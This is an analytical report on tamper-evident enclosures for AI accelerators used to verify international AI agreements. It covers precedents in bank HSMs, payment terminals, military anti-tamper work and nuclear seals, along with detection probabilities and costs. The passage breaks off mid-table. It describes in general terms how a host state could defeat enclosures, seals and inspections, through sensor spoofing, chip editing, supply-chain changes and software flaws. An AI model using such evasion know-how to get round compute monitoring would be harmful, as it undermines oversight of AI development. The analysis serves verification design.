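Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 is a closer precedent for AI hardware than any IBM card because it encloses a whole small server. The company's SRX1 holds several R1 units, according to CyberSecTools' *Private Machines ENFORCER*. In HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, the company claims that the SRX1 is the first "cloud-ready server" certified at Level 4 and that nobody can reach the data inside, even with physical access. CyberSecTools also says the company first developed the technology for the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

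NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) lists four hardware versions of the R1. Their names include A2SDi, X10SDV, M11SDV and X11SDV, which are also the names of four series of small Supermicro server boards. Private Machines therefore seems to have put one type of enclosure around several commercial boards, much as a maker of AI enclosures would have to. The processors on those boards use between about 10 and 110 watts, so the highest-power ones give off several times as much heat as an IBM card. A single Rubin accelerator gives off about 20 times as much heat as those processors.

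### Payment terminals and the points system

A payment terminal reads a customer's card and PIN in a shop, where the owner or an employee might want to steal that data. The person who holds the device may be the attacker, and in this respect a terminal resembles an accelerator under an agreement more than an HSM does. Manufacturers ship tens of millions of terminals a year, many with a security mesh inside, so meshes can be cheap enough for mass production.

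The Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council, founded by the large card companies, sets the rules for terminals and for the HSMs that process payments. Its laboratories devise attacks on a device and give each one points for the time, skill, knowledge, equipment and access it requires. The device passes if every attack they find scores enough points. Immler and colleagues explain that making a hole does not count as an attack by itself. The laboratories score everything a thief would have to do to exploit the device, and they assume that some attack will always be possible.

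Under version 4 of the terminal rules, an attack that plants a bug or extracts secrets must score at least 26 points, with at least 13 of them for carrying out the attack rather than working it out. This distinction would be useful to a verifier, because a state altering 10,000 enclosures would work out the attack once but have to carry it out 10,000 times. The thresholds would be too low, though, because the council chose them with criminals in mind, and a state could easily assemble the specialists and equipment that add to an attack's score.

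The PCI council also approves some HSMs only for controlled environments, where locks, guards and access rules provide part of the protection. This is reasonable for a bank that guards its own keys, but a verifier could not rely on such an approval because the guards would work for the host.

The council publishes its general requirements but not its detailed instructions for laboratories, which specify details such as the width of the mesh tracks. The instructions are officially available only under a confidentiality agreement, but Immler and colleagues note that a copy can be found on the Chinese site Baidu. An attacker willing to use that copy can therefore read them more easily than an outsider who follows the rules.

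### What has failed in certified devices

Petrie and Aarne write that nobody has publicly broken the top-rated IBM and Private Machines devices, though someone did break an older IBM coprocessor. In the best-known attack on IBM's coprocessors, in 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from a 4758 running IBM's banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture, without penetrating the mesh. They used a series of permitted commands that made the card release its keys in a form they could crack. They needed about 20 minutes of access with one bank employee's permissions, a circuit board costing less than 1,000 dollars, and about two days of computing.

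The 4758's Level 4 certificate covered the hardware and the basic firmware but not the banking software. The enclosure worked as certified, but the keys were still lost through that software. IBM issued a corrected version in early 2002. One of the two 4770 modules now awaiting a FIPS 140-3 decision includes the Common Cryptographic Architecture, so the review should cover the kind of software that failed in 2001.

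Software flaws have also compromised other HSMs. In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, of the French company Ledger, exploited programming errors over the normal data connection of another manufacturer's module to take full control of it and read its secrets. A guarantee processor would face the same danger, since it has to accept updates and handle data from a host that may be hostile. This is a good reason to keep the processor simple and to publish its design.

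In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson described a physical weakness in two models of payment terminal that were common in British shops. The makers had surrounded the processor and its keys with sensors but had not protected the line that carries data between the customer's card and the terminal. With simple tools, the researchers could tap this line from outside without setting off an alarm. It carried the account details and the PIN, which were enough to make a working copy of the card's magnetic stripe.

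Certification had failed here too, as both terminals had passed Visa's evaluation. The British banks' trade body also described them as evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international security scheme, but neither had a certificate under that scheme. The researchers asked for the evaluation reports but did not get them. Later PCI rules set a separate threshold for attacks on the card reader, which was 20 points in version 4. Card issuers began putting different security codes on the chip and the magnetic stripe, so that criminals could no longer use data tapped from the chip to make a working stripe.

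An AI enclosure could easily repeat the terminal makers' mistake. Even a perfect mesh around the guarantee processor would be of little use if the host could reach the wires that carry readings from the accelerator to the processor. The boundary has to enclose every path the evidence depends on, and someone other than the manufacturer has to check that it does.

The best enclosures have no known breaks, which is mildly reassuring. But few independent researchers have had the chance to attack them, because the devices are expensive and each failed attempt destroys one. Intelligence agencies may have tried to break them, but they would not publish a success.

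### Military equipment

Under Directive 5200.47E, from 2015, the US Department of Defense's "anti-tamper" programme aims to prevent or delay the exploitation of "critical program information", meaning the parts of a weapon that give American forces a technical advantage. Each weapons programme must determine whether its system contains such information and, if so, plan, pay for and test the protection. The Air Force oversees this work across the department.

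The directive covers both the equipment that American forces use and the versions that the United States exports. An exported weapon is the closest parallel to an accelerator under an agreement between states, because the buyer owns it, keeps it in its own workshops and may have good reasons to look inside. However, a single dismantled missile can reveal a design, so the protection has to hold in every unit, whereas an AI verifier mainly needs to notice tampering on a large scale. Delaying an attacker is useful to an army because its technology loses value with age, but it would be less useful to a verifier unless inspectors arrived before the attacker succeeded.

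Public audits show that the programme had a difficult start. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that managers disagreed about which technologies were critical. It also found that adding protection late in a weapon's development took extra time and money, and that some of the techniques managers needed were not ready. In 2008 it reported that the department still lacked common direction for carrying out its policy. These audits are too old to show how well the techniques work now, but they suggest that designers should plan the enclosure together with the hardware rather than add strong protection to finished accelerators.

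The department's public documents mostly cover duties and procedures. It classifies or restricts the protection techniques, the level of protection each system must reach and the results of trial attacks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether military enclosures are far ahead of commercial ones or share their weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne report only rumours of American government projects that may have more advanced defences. The battery-free cover that Immler and colleagues built is one of the few published results with a military connection, since six of its nine developers worked at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation.

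Even if better military technology exists, a treaty might not be able to use it. Rivals would be unwilling to trust a state's best enclosure without examining it, but by examining it they might learn how to open that state's captured or exported weapons. Only technology that its owner is willing to disclose can therefore count as mature for use in a shared enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne found little public information about the defences in the IBM and Private Machines devices, and they think these commercial makers are probably relying on secrecy as well. Keeping a mesh layout secret hinders a thief who has stolen one HSM, but it would be much less effective against a state that owned thousands of enclosures and could destroy dozens to learn how they work.

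### From a card to an accelerator board

The table compares IBM's 4769 with a board that carries two Rubin accelerators. The 4769's surface area is an estimate that assumes the standard dimensions of a short plug-in card, and its data rate is calculated from its four-lane connection.

| | HSM card (IBM 4769) | Accelerator board (two Rubin accelerators) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 23 W at most | 3,600 to 4,600 W for the accelerators alone |
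| Surface to protect | Less than 0.04 m² | About 0.3 m² |
| Data connection | About 4 GB/s | 7,200 GB/s to other accelerators, 400 GB/s to the wider network |
| Cooling | Room air at 5 to 40 °C | Liquid that enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C |
| Service life | Several years, with new batteries when needed | About 3 to 4 years at the frontier after the next generation appears |
| Units deployed | No public total | 50,000 boards in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators |
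| Repair | Replace the card | Replace or repair a very expensive board |

The board has about eight times the surface area of the card but gives off at least 150 times the heat, so the heat per square metre is roughly 20 to 25 times as high. Suppose the mesh and resin together are 3 millimetres thick and conduct heat about as well as ordinary plastic (0.3 watts per metre per degree). If the heat spread evenly over the surface, the inside of the card would be about 6 degrees warmer than the outside, and the inside of the board 120 to 150 degrees warmer. Makers therefore cannot simply enlarge the resin-filled package that protects an HSM.

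The electronics behind the wall need much less change. A designer could reuse the small memory that an alarm clears instantly, the encrypted storage that depends on it, and the separate limits for pausing and erasing. The signed device identity that a card uses to prove it is genuine would also carry over, and the voltage and temperature sensors would only need new settings. Manufacturers can already produce fine meshes for small devices and simpler meshes by the million. Nobody has publicly shown that they can make fine meshes large enough for a tray or rack and keep them free of false alarms for years.

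An HSM-grade enclosure might fit around the guarantee processor alone. Petrie and Aarne want this processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing blocks on a Blackwell chip. If it were as efficient as the chip, it would need about 1/192 of the chip's 1,200 watts, or 6 watts. That is well within what an IBM card gives off, so heat would not be an obstacle. The connection would be, because a guarantee processor in the network card would have to handle 200 gigabytes per second, about 50 times as much as the IBM 4769's link can carry. The accelerator and the wires connecting it to the guarantee processor would also need their own outer enclosure. For verification, this could be a simpler enclosure that only leaves evidence of entry.

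## Could a state's laboratories defeat the enclosure unnoticed?

A state's laboratories could probably defeat a single enclosure. Petrie and Aarne expect this even of the best current designs, but find it hard to say how much defeating each further device would cost. A host that wanted to cheat on a large scale would have to pay that cost thousands of times. In the first part of the series, Petrie and colleagues say that flexHEG devices must be robust to tampering "even from state-level adversaries". If Petrie and Aarne are right, no existing enclosure meets that requirement, and the case for using one against a state depends on whether the state could defeat thousands of them without anybody noticing.

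### What a state would need

A host state that wants to defeat the enclosure unnoticed must get inside, alter the hardware, keep it working and leave an enclosure that the next inspector will accept. The physical attacks fall into four broad classes.

| Class of attack | What it requires | Does the work repeat for each device? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past the sensors and repairing the wall | Skilled technicians, precise tools and many enclosures to practise on | Yes |
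| Deceiving the sensors, so that they report an intact wall | An electronics laboratory and detailed knowledge of the monitoring circuit | Partly, since the host can reuse its equipment |
| Editing the circuits of a chip | A laboratory of the kind chip makers use to find faults, with specialised instruments and operators | Yes |
| Interfering before anyone closes the enclosure | Access to the design, the factory or a shipment | No, one change can affect a whole production run |

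Petrie and Aarne also list attacks that don't require tampering with the enclosure, such as exploiting a software flaw, stealing the keys that authorise devices, or secretly linking two clusters that are supposed to be separate.

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting would mostly attack software. Well-funded non-state groups could buy equipment that infers secrets from a chip's power consumption or disturbs its voltage at a critical moment. States can also use laboratories that open, read and rewire chips. Ansari thinks even a very capable state could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and so considers tampering during design, packaging or manufacture the more serious danger.

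An enclosure has an advantage here over designs that rely on the chip alone. One such design would scatter thousands of tiny locks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari doubts that a lock this small has room for the usual defences against power measurement and voltage disturbance, whereas an enclosure's designer can concentrate the defences in one wall. Petrie and Aarne would combine an enclosure with protection on the chip itself. An attacker would then probably need an instrument that cuts circuits with an ion beam, and the enclosure would make it harder to get that instrument into position.

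### What Los Alamos found out about seals

No one has published a trial in which people tried to defeat thousands of advanced enclosures, but there is a good deal of evidence about security seals, which are simpler. The Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied seals for about 15 years. The team defined defeating a seal as removing it and then putting back the original or a counterfeit without detection.

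Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, reported 289 attacks and at least one success against every seal they tested. Four years later the team had 393 attacks on 244 kinds of seal, from simple mechanical ones to electronic ones, with prices that differed by a factor of 10,000. The results were no better. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, gives these figures for the fastest attack on each seal by one practised person using simple tools:

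| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same kind | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

More expensive seals took barely longer to defeat, with each extra dollar in price adding an average of 0.3 seconds. *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) reports that at least 20 of the seals were in nuclear use somewhere in the world, and that these could also be defeated quickly by simple methods.

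Seals would add very little to the work of tampering with accelerators on a large scale. At 43 seconds each, one practised person could defeat 10,000 seals in about 120 hours, or three working weeks, with supplies costing about 900 dollars. Petrie and Aarne doubt that a host could defeat the seals on a large share of its accelerators without detection. If the scale of the task does offer protection, that protection would have to come from the need to shut down, alter and restart the machines, which takes longer and is easier to notice than defeating the seals.

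The team proved only 7 per cent of its 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals, and tested another 7 per cent less formally. Seal users accepted 22 per cent after a demonstration and 30 per cent after a briefing. The team relied on its own judgement for the remaining 34 per cent because there was no user to consult. It counted an attack as successful if it fooled the normal inspection procedure, though a more thorough inspection might have caught it. Johnston says that 60 per cent of the attacks have simple, cheap countermeasures, most often a change in how people install or inspect the seal, and that another 27 per cent have feasible but less convenient ones.

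Some attacks would probably escape any inspection. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, rank attacks by how thorough an inspection each can escape, from the usual check to the best forensic analysis. For about 15 per cent of the 289 attacks then known, they could not name any method that would reveal the tampering.

The Los Alamos figures are for seals, which protect only one joint, so they are weak evidence of the cost of defeating a bank-grade enclosure with a mesh on every wall. They are much more relevant to the adapted seals and locks that could be installed in data centres soonest.

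### Evidence that a host cannot forge

Johnston and his co-workers came to believe that ordinary seals have a basic flaw. An opened seal must preserve the sign of entry until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the sign or fit a fresh copy of the seal. They proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which starts with a secret and erases it on entry, so the intruder has nothing to hide and does not know what to put in a copy.

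Their prototype, the Time Trap, used less than eight dollars' worth of parts. When someone opens the container, it displays the time and a code for that minute, then erases the codes for all later times. An intruder who closes the container again cannot make it show the right code when the inspector opens it. Enclosures that erase a signing key, or that send a regular "all OK" message, work on the same principle. A state would have to extract the secret before the enclosure destroyed it to forge their evidence, which should be much harder than copying a piece of plastic or metal.

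The same paper points out that under a treaty the suspect owns the building and keeps the inspectors out most of the time. Inspectors may even have to watch while the suspect's staff attach the seal, which gives the staff a chance to leave it partly open or swap it for another. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, found few seals that seemed designed for disarmament.

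A host could also recruit an inspector, who could then report a tampered enclosure as intact, however good its sensors. In 2005 Johnston and colleagues criticised the IAEA for doing little or no background checking on its staff.

### What has changed in nuclear seals

For more than 50 years, the IAEA's standard seal was a small metal cup that closed over the ends of a wire loop. Nuclear Engineering International reports that before each seal was used, staff scratched and soldered the inside of the cup to make a unique pattern, which they photographed. Months or years later, an inspector cut the wire and sent the seal back to headquarters, where specialists opened it, compared the pattern with the photograph, and looked and felt for signs of tampering. The material cost about a dollar, but examining the returned seals took the work of about two people, and their judgement was partly subjective.

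The replacement, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and has a unique pattern etched into its surface. The inspector takes three reference photographs with a special reader when attaching the seal, and compares them with new ones at the next visit. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021), written by IAEA staff, gives quicker results as a reason for checking seals in the field. When Nuclear Engineering International described the seal, the IAEA had begun pilot use and planned to replace all the metal seals with it.

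Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories have made seals from a material that "bruises". It contains a chemical that turns brown when damage lets in oxygen. The stain is obvious within a day and permanent. Randomly mixed coloured beads also make each seal hard to copy. The team has made whole containers from the same material, and the stain can show where they were attacked.

These designs address two of the weaknesses that the Los Alamos team exploited, which were that evidence of tampering could be erased and seals could easily be copied. But the article has no figures on how often an inspector catches a skilled attack on either design. AI verification would also require far more seals than the IAEA uses. The IAEA uses about 18,000 a year worldwide, while a single data centre with 100,000 accelerators has about 25,000 trays.

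### The argument from scale

If states can defeat any enclosure, verification may still work because they would have to defeat so many. The argument has four premises:

1. The host needs many accelerators to gain anything important.
2. It has to alter each of them.
3. Each alteration leaves a trace that an inspector has some chance of noticing.
4. The host loses if the verifier finds even one.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches how inspections could use this. Inspectors would choose chips at random from a register, the operator would produce them, and inspectors would examine them for tampering. Video cameras in data centres, warehouses and along transport routes would provide a second layer.

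Let p be the share of devices the host has altered, q the chance that a check of an altered device reveals the alteration, and n the number of devices checked. A single random check then exposes the host with probability pq, and the chance that at least one of n checks does so is

1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

The table shows the result for 300 checks.

| Share altered (p) | q = 100% | q = 50% | q = 5% | q = 1% |
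|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 14% | 3% |
| 10% | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | 78% | 26% |

If 1 per cent of devices are altered, lowering q from 100 to 5 per cent cuts the chance of detection from 95 to 14 per cent. Restoring it to 95 per cent would take about 6,000 checks, or about 30,000 if q were 1 per cent. The verifier can choose n, and p has a lower limit because the host must alter enough devices to achieve its aims. But q depends on how well the host's laboratories can repair an enclosure and how well the inspectors can examine it, and neither side's skill is public.

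### Can anyone measure q?

The only direct way to estimate q is to have skilled people attack the enclosures. A test team opens and repairs some units, mixes them with untouched ones and gives them all to inspectors who don't know which are which. If the inspectors pick out all of just five altered units, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that q is at least 55 per cent for that attack, but a state may have a better attack that inspectors are less likely to detect.

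Johnston and Garcia explain why such tests tend to overstate a product's security. Organisations often send their best inspectors, who know they are being tested and look harder than usual. The attackers have limited time and money. Los Alamos often received only one sample and had to return it undamaged, although a thorough study needs dozens or hundreds. Sometimes the manufacturer or seller does the testing. Testing also has no natural end, because someone may find a better attack years later. A measured q is therefore best read as an upper limit on what inspectors would achieve against a state.

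The formula also assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, inspectors may either know how to recognise a certain kind of repair or not. Suppose there is an even chance that their method can reveal the host's technique, and that if it can, it reveals every case they check. The average q is then 50 per cent, but the chance of detection after 300 checks is only about 48 per cent, compared with 78 per cent in the table. It rises to 50 per cent with 3,000 checks and can go no higher. A larger sample doesn't help if the method misses the technique every time, so it would be better to use several different kinds of inspection, including taking some units apart in a laboratory.

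Johnston and Garcia also point out that stricter checks produce more false accusations. If 1 per cent of untouched enclosures look suspicious, each round of 300 checks produces about three false alarms. With p at 1 per cent and q at 5 per cent, inspectors would discover real tampering only about once in seven rounds, after about twenty false alarms. The verifier would need a second, more reliable test to tell real tampering from false alarms, and inspectors who had dismissed twenty false alarms might well dismiss the real case too.

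### Testing the premises

The number of checks has to grow with the size of the country's fleet, because a cheat may need only a few thousand accelerators. Meta used about 16,000 for Llama 3. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 somewhat restricted accelerators in 56 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. Those 2,048 would be about 2 per cent of a fleet of 100,000, and 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one if q is 50 per cent. In a fleet of a million, they would be about 0.2 per cent, and the chance would fall to 26 per cent.

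A smaller cluster is even harder to find. If a host with 100,000 accelerators altered only the 72 in one rack, each in its own enclosure, 300 perfect checks would have only a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one. An agreement that sets a very low limit on training therefore needs much larger samples, or rack-sized enclosures, which are few enough for inspectors to examine them all.

Petrie and Aarne add that a host with only a few altered devices could report them as lost or unavailable when inspectors asked for them. The verifier would have to treat missing devices as suspicious. Baker suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period, so that operators cannot always claim to have just shipped the chips selected for inspection.

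A host that attacks the enclosures has to alter each device separately. A flaw in the guarantee processor's software would let it change every device with a single program, without marking any enclosure. A stolen authorisation key could have much the same effect. Certified bank devices have already been defeated through software flaws while their enclosures remained intact.

A change made at the factory would also get past any inspection of the seal. To find it, the verifier would have to take finished chips apart, destroying them, and compare them with the published design. The more chips the attacker alters, the easier the change is to find. If every chip contains it and each examination has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it, the verifier would have to examine about 60 chips for a 95 per cent chance of detection. If only 1 per cent of chips contain it, the number rises to about 6,000.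 Again, these figures don't hold if the method of examination has a blind spot that hides the change.

If the method leaves no trace, q is zero and no number of enclosure checks will help. Altering many accelerators could still expose the host, because each alteration is another chance to make a mistake elsewhere. A camera may record a tray leaving the hall, a status message may fail to arrive, or a technician may talk. If each alteration carries a risk s of such a slip, the chance of at least one slip in N alterations is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. If s is one in a thousand, this chance is 87 per cent for 2,048 accelerators and almost 100 per cent for 10,000. If s is one in 100,000, it is about 2 per cent and 10 per cent. Nobody knows s any better than q, and a state that runs the building can do a lot to reduce s. But the two risks have different causes, so the host would have to control both.

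Ansari calls editing thousands of chips economically implausible but doesn't estimate the cost. If each chip occupied one instrument for a full day, 27 instruments could process almost 10,000 chips in a year. Many states could afford a laboratory that large. The work would also become cheaper. If the cost per chip fell by a fifth each time the total number of chips edited doubled, the ten-thousandth chip would cost about 5 per cent as much as the first. The seal attacks also became cheaper with repetition, with a median cost of 5 dollars for the tools and 9 cents for each further seal.

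Failed attempts may limit the host more than money does. Petrie and Aarne list the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost per device among the factors that determine whether hardware attacks can scale. If half the attempts ruined the chip, a host that wanted 10,000 altered accelerators would also have to explain 10,000 ruined ones. A fleet of 100,000 might normally discard about 1,350 a year, if one hardware fault in ten leads to a replacement. A verifier that kept good records would notice the excess even if no enclosure showed signs of tampering.

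**Is one discovery enough?** A host could blame a single opened enclosure on an accident or a disloyal employee, so the first discovery would more likely lead to a larger search than to a verdict. If the verifier then checked 3,000 more devices, with p at 1 per cent and q at 50 per cent, it would expect to find about 15 altered ones, which the host would find harder to explain.

Even then, a response may take years. Baker recounts that the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles about five years after Russia began developing the missile. The missile may have been impossible to recognise as a violation until late in its testing, and Baker thinks the discovery probably still came before Russia gained a major advantage. A two-month AI training run would be finished long before a response that slow.

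If the host state stops hiding its tampering, it no longer has to repair anything, which removes much of the difficulty. Petrie and Aarne warn that once the state's specialists had found a flaw, they could exploit it across the whole fleet. If they could process 1,000 accelerators a day and the enclosures destroyed half of them, the state would have 50,000 usable accelerators after 100 days. It would have lost the other half of its fleet, and other states would have had about three months to respond.

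The state could also prepare in secret. If it opened only ten enclosures out of 100,000 to develop its method, 300 random inspections would have a 3 per cent chance of finding one of them, even if inspectors could always recognise an opened enclosure. Other states should therefore assume that a host planning to leave the agreement would already know how to open its enclosures.

### How much security is enough?

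Ansari proposes a different standard for each kind of attacker. Tampering should cost companies and groups without state backing more than compliance. Tampering by states should leave evidence that can later be found through inspections, examination of sectioned chips or inconsistencies in the register. Petrie and Aarne use a similar test of whether the cost and risk of cheating outweigh the benefit for most parties in most circumstances.

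They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where imperfect verification made secret violations harder. The example is discouraging because the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

Nuclear safeguards are a better model. Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia made plans to. During much of that time, the Los Alamos team could defeat seals in nuclear use with simple tools. This suggests that a system of accounts, cameras, measurements and visits can deter states even if one of its parts is weak. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the record would not include a diversion that nobody discovered. States that wanted weapons could also build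 secret facilities, which the older safeguards repeatedly failed to detect. Inspectors mostly learned of these from intelligence agencies.

The IAEA also gives some sites more attention than others. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the agency works out the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take. The agency sets higher detection goals and makes more frequent checks for routes that are short or involve the most sensitive material. It then sets a performance target for detecting each step of a route and relies on better randomisation to meet the targets efficiently.

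An AI agreement could set its standard in the same way, starting from the smallest secret training run that matters and the time it would take. The table shows how many checks a national fleet of one million individually enclosed accelerators would need for a 90 per cent chance of detection before the run ended. The figures are for a host that alters the machines just before the run begins.

| Secret training run | Checks needed if q = 50% | Checks needed if q = 5% |
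|---|---|---|
| 16,000 accelerators for 54 days | About 290 (5 a day) | About 2,900 (53 a day) |
| 2,048 accelerators for 56 days | About 2,250 (40 a day) | About 22,500 (400 a day) |

An enclosure with a q of 50 per cent would be far from "tamper-proof", but inspectors could probably use it to police runs of either size. With a q of 5 per cent, they would need a substantial inspectorate to police the larger run, and could not police the smaller one unless other evidence narrowed the search.

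The IAEA classes any route of two years or less as "near term", but an AI verifier would have much less time. Ansari also notes that nuclear material gives off radiation that detectors can pick up at a border, while chips do not, and that a trained model is data, which its owner can copy as soon as it exists. Inspectors may still be able to recover diverted uranium, but if they find altered accelerators only after a training run has ended, they cannot take back the model.

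## What would enclosures cost in a large data centre?

Enclosures around trays would add roughly 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of a new data centre if the accelerators already encrypt their links and repairs go smoothly. If several things went wrong at once, the increase could reach 10 per cent. These figures come from adding up parts, labour and lost time, because nobody seems to have published a price for a sealed accelerator board or tray.

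Published statements about the cost of enclosures are short. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues saw "no major reasons to expect a high marginal cost", but added that it would depend on the design. They also mentioned a flexHEG prototype that was to cost less than $5,000 per unit. Most of that was for the AI processor, which leaves under $2,500 for everything else, but the prototype was not intended to meet all the security requirements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that the extra features might not raise the price of leading chips by a large percentage, because the chips are already so expensive. That is plausible, but it leaves out most of the costs that arise after an enclosure is sealed.

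### How much would be too much?

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that owners would accept an increase in data-centre cost of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary conditions, 5 per cent if regulation requires the enclosures, and 20 per cent with high-level political support.

Converting these limits into dollars requires the full cost of an accelerator, including its share of the building, power supply and network. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build, and that a current rack draws 120 kilowatts. If the whole gigawatt went to racks of 72 accelerators, the data centre would hold 600,000 accelerators, at $58,000 to $100,000 each. With Vera Rubin racks, which draw 227 kilowatts, it would hold about 317,000, at $110,000 to $190,000 each. Cooling takes some of the power, so the true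 cost per accelerator is somewhat higher. A round figure of $100,000 is at the top of the first range and just below the second. At that cost, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would be a $10 billion investment.

| Acceptable increase | Conditions | Per accelerator | Cluster of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2% | Ordinary | $1,000–2,000 | $100–200 million |
| 5% | Regulation requires it | $5,000 | $500 million |
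| 20% | High-level political support | $20,000 | $2 billion |

Lost time counts against the same limits. An accelerator that costs $100,000 and stays in service for four years costs its owner about $68 a day, whether or not it is working, so losing 1 per cent of its time costs as much as adding $1,000 of hardware.

### Building the enclosure

In this example, a tray holds four accelerators and has about 0.8 square metres of wall covered by a mesh. An alarm erases the keys and halts the tray until an inspector has examined it.

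The monitoring circuit that Götte and Scheuermann built uses less than 10 euros' worth of components. It is uncertain how much mesh one circuit could monitor in a product, but if each covered 0.02 to 0.08 square metres, a tray would need 10 to 40 circuits. Doubling or tripling the price of the parts to allow for manufacturing and testing gives a cost of $50 to $300 per accelerator. A chip to hold the keys adds almost nothing, since *ESAU* (2026), a paper on security for networked devices, lists a common type at 20 to 80 cents in lots of 4,000.

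The cost of the mesh depends on whether ordinary circuit boards are good enough, and Götte and Scheuermann's results suggest they are. At an assumed price of $100 per square metre for ordinary boards, the mesh would cost $20 per accelerator. If it needed a specialised material, at an assumed $5,000 per square metre, it would cost $1,000 per accelerator.

For cooling, suppose the protected pipe openings or a small heat exchanger cost $200 to $2,000 per tray, or $50 to $500 per accelerator. A heat exchanger would also use more electricity. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts the running costs of a one-gigawatt site at about $1 billion a year, or $1,700 to $3,200 per accelerator. Even if the exchanger raised running costs by 5 per cent, it would add at most about $630 per accelerator over four years.

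Encryption could add nothing to the cost of an enclosure, or it could cost more than everything else in it. VentureBeat notes that NVIDIA's newest racks already encrypt every bus, so their buyers have already paid for the circuits. The newsletter *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support this kind of protection in late 2025. An accelerator without dedicated circuits would have to do the encryption itself. Petrie and Aarne's figure for encrypting the interconnect is 3 per cent of computing power, which would be equivalent to $3,000.

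A poor implementation of encryption could slow accelerators far more. The blog post *GPU Confidential Computing* cites a benchmark in which NVIDIA's Hopper generation lost less than 7 per cent of its speed on most language-model requests, but it gives a worst case of a 41-fold slowdown, in training spread over several GPUs. Even a 7 per cent loss would exceed the limit for enclosures required by regulation. Dedicated encryption circuits are therefore almost essential for enclosures smaller than a rack.

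Assembly is cheap by comparison. A technician would spend one to five hours on each tray, which at $100 an hour comes to $25 to $125 per accelerator. Running the machines hard for two weeks before sealing, to weed out weak ones, would add about $960 if they did no useful work. An owner could avoid most of that cost by running ordinary jobs that need no certificate during those two weeks.

### Keeping it closed

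At the fault rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 13,500 hardware faults a year. When a repair requires opening a tray, all four of its accelerators are out of the cluster until a supervised workshop has repaired it. If one fault in ten requires opening a tray and each tray is away for a week, about 26 trays are missing at any time. That is 0.1 per cent of the cluster, and the spares to cover it cost $100 per accelerator in the cluster. If half the faults require opening a tray and each tray is away for four weeks, about 520 trays are missing and the spares cost $2,100 per accelerator.

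False alarms are cheap if they do no damage. If a tray stands idle for a week after each one, the cost over its life is about $2 per accelerator at one false alarm per 1,000 years of operation, and about $200 at one per 10 years. If every alarm destroyed the tray, replacements would cost $400 at the lower rate and $40,000 at the higher, which is twice the most generous limit. To keep these losses alone below 2 per cent of the cluster over four years, a destructive enclosure could have no more than one false alarm per 200 years.

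If a resident team of 10 to 50 inspectors costs $300,000 per person per year, including travel, housing and support staff, the cost over four years is $120 to $600 per accelerator. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call on-site inspections effective but labour-intensive and would keep them for high-risk cases. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting them to randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters.

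Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment works, so even random checks would take longer than reading labels. They describe a 2026 American indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial-number stickers.

Inspections can also interrupt training. If an inspector removes a working tray without warning, a job that uses the whole cluster may have to stop and restart. A ten-minute stop of 100,000 accelerators wastes about $48,000 of their time. One such stop a day would cost about $700 per accelerator over four years. Inspectors would avoid nearly all of this cost if they chose only idle trays, but the host could then predict which trays they would check. It would be better to choose trays at random, keep them under observation,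 and examine them the next time a fault stops the job.

### The total

The table gives the cost per accelerator over four years. The middle column is the geometric mean of the low and high figures, which suits ranges this wide, except that the middle figure for encryption is zero because the newest racks include encryption.

| Item | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing electronics | $50 | $120 | $300 | Götte and Scheuermann's parts price; assumed number of circuits |
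| Mesh | $20 | $140 | $1,000 | Assumed price per square metre |
| Altered cooling | $50 | $230 | $1,100 | Assumed hardware price; published running costs |
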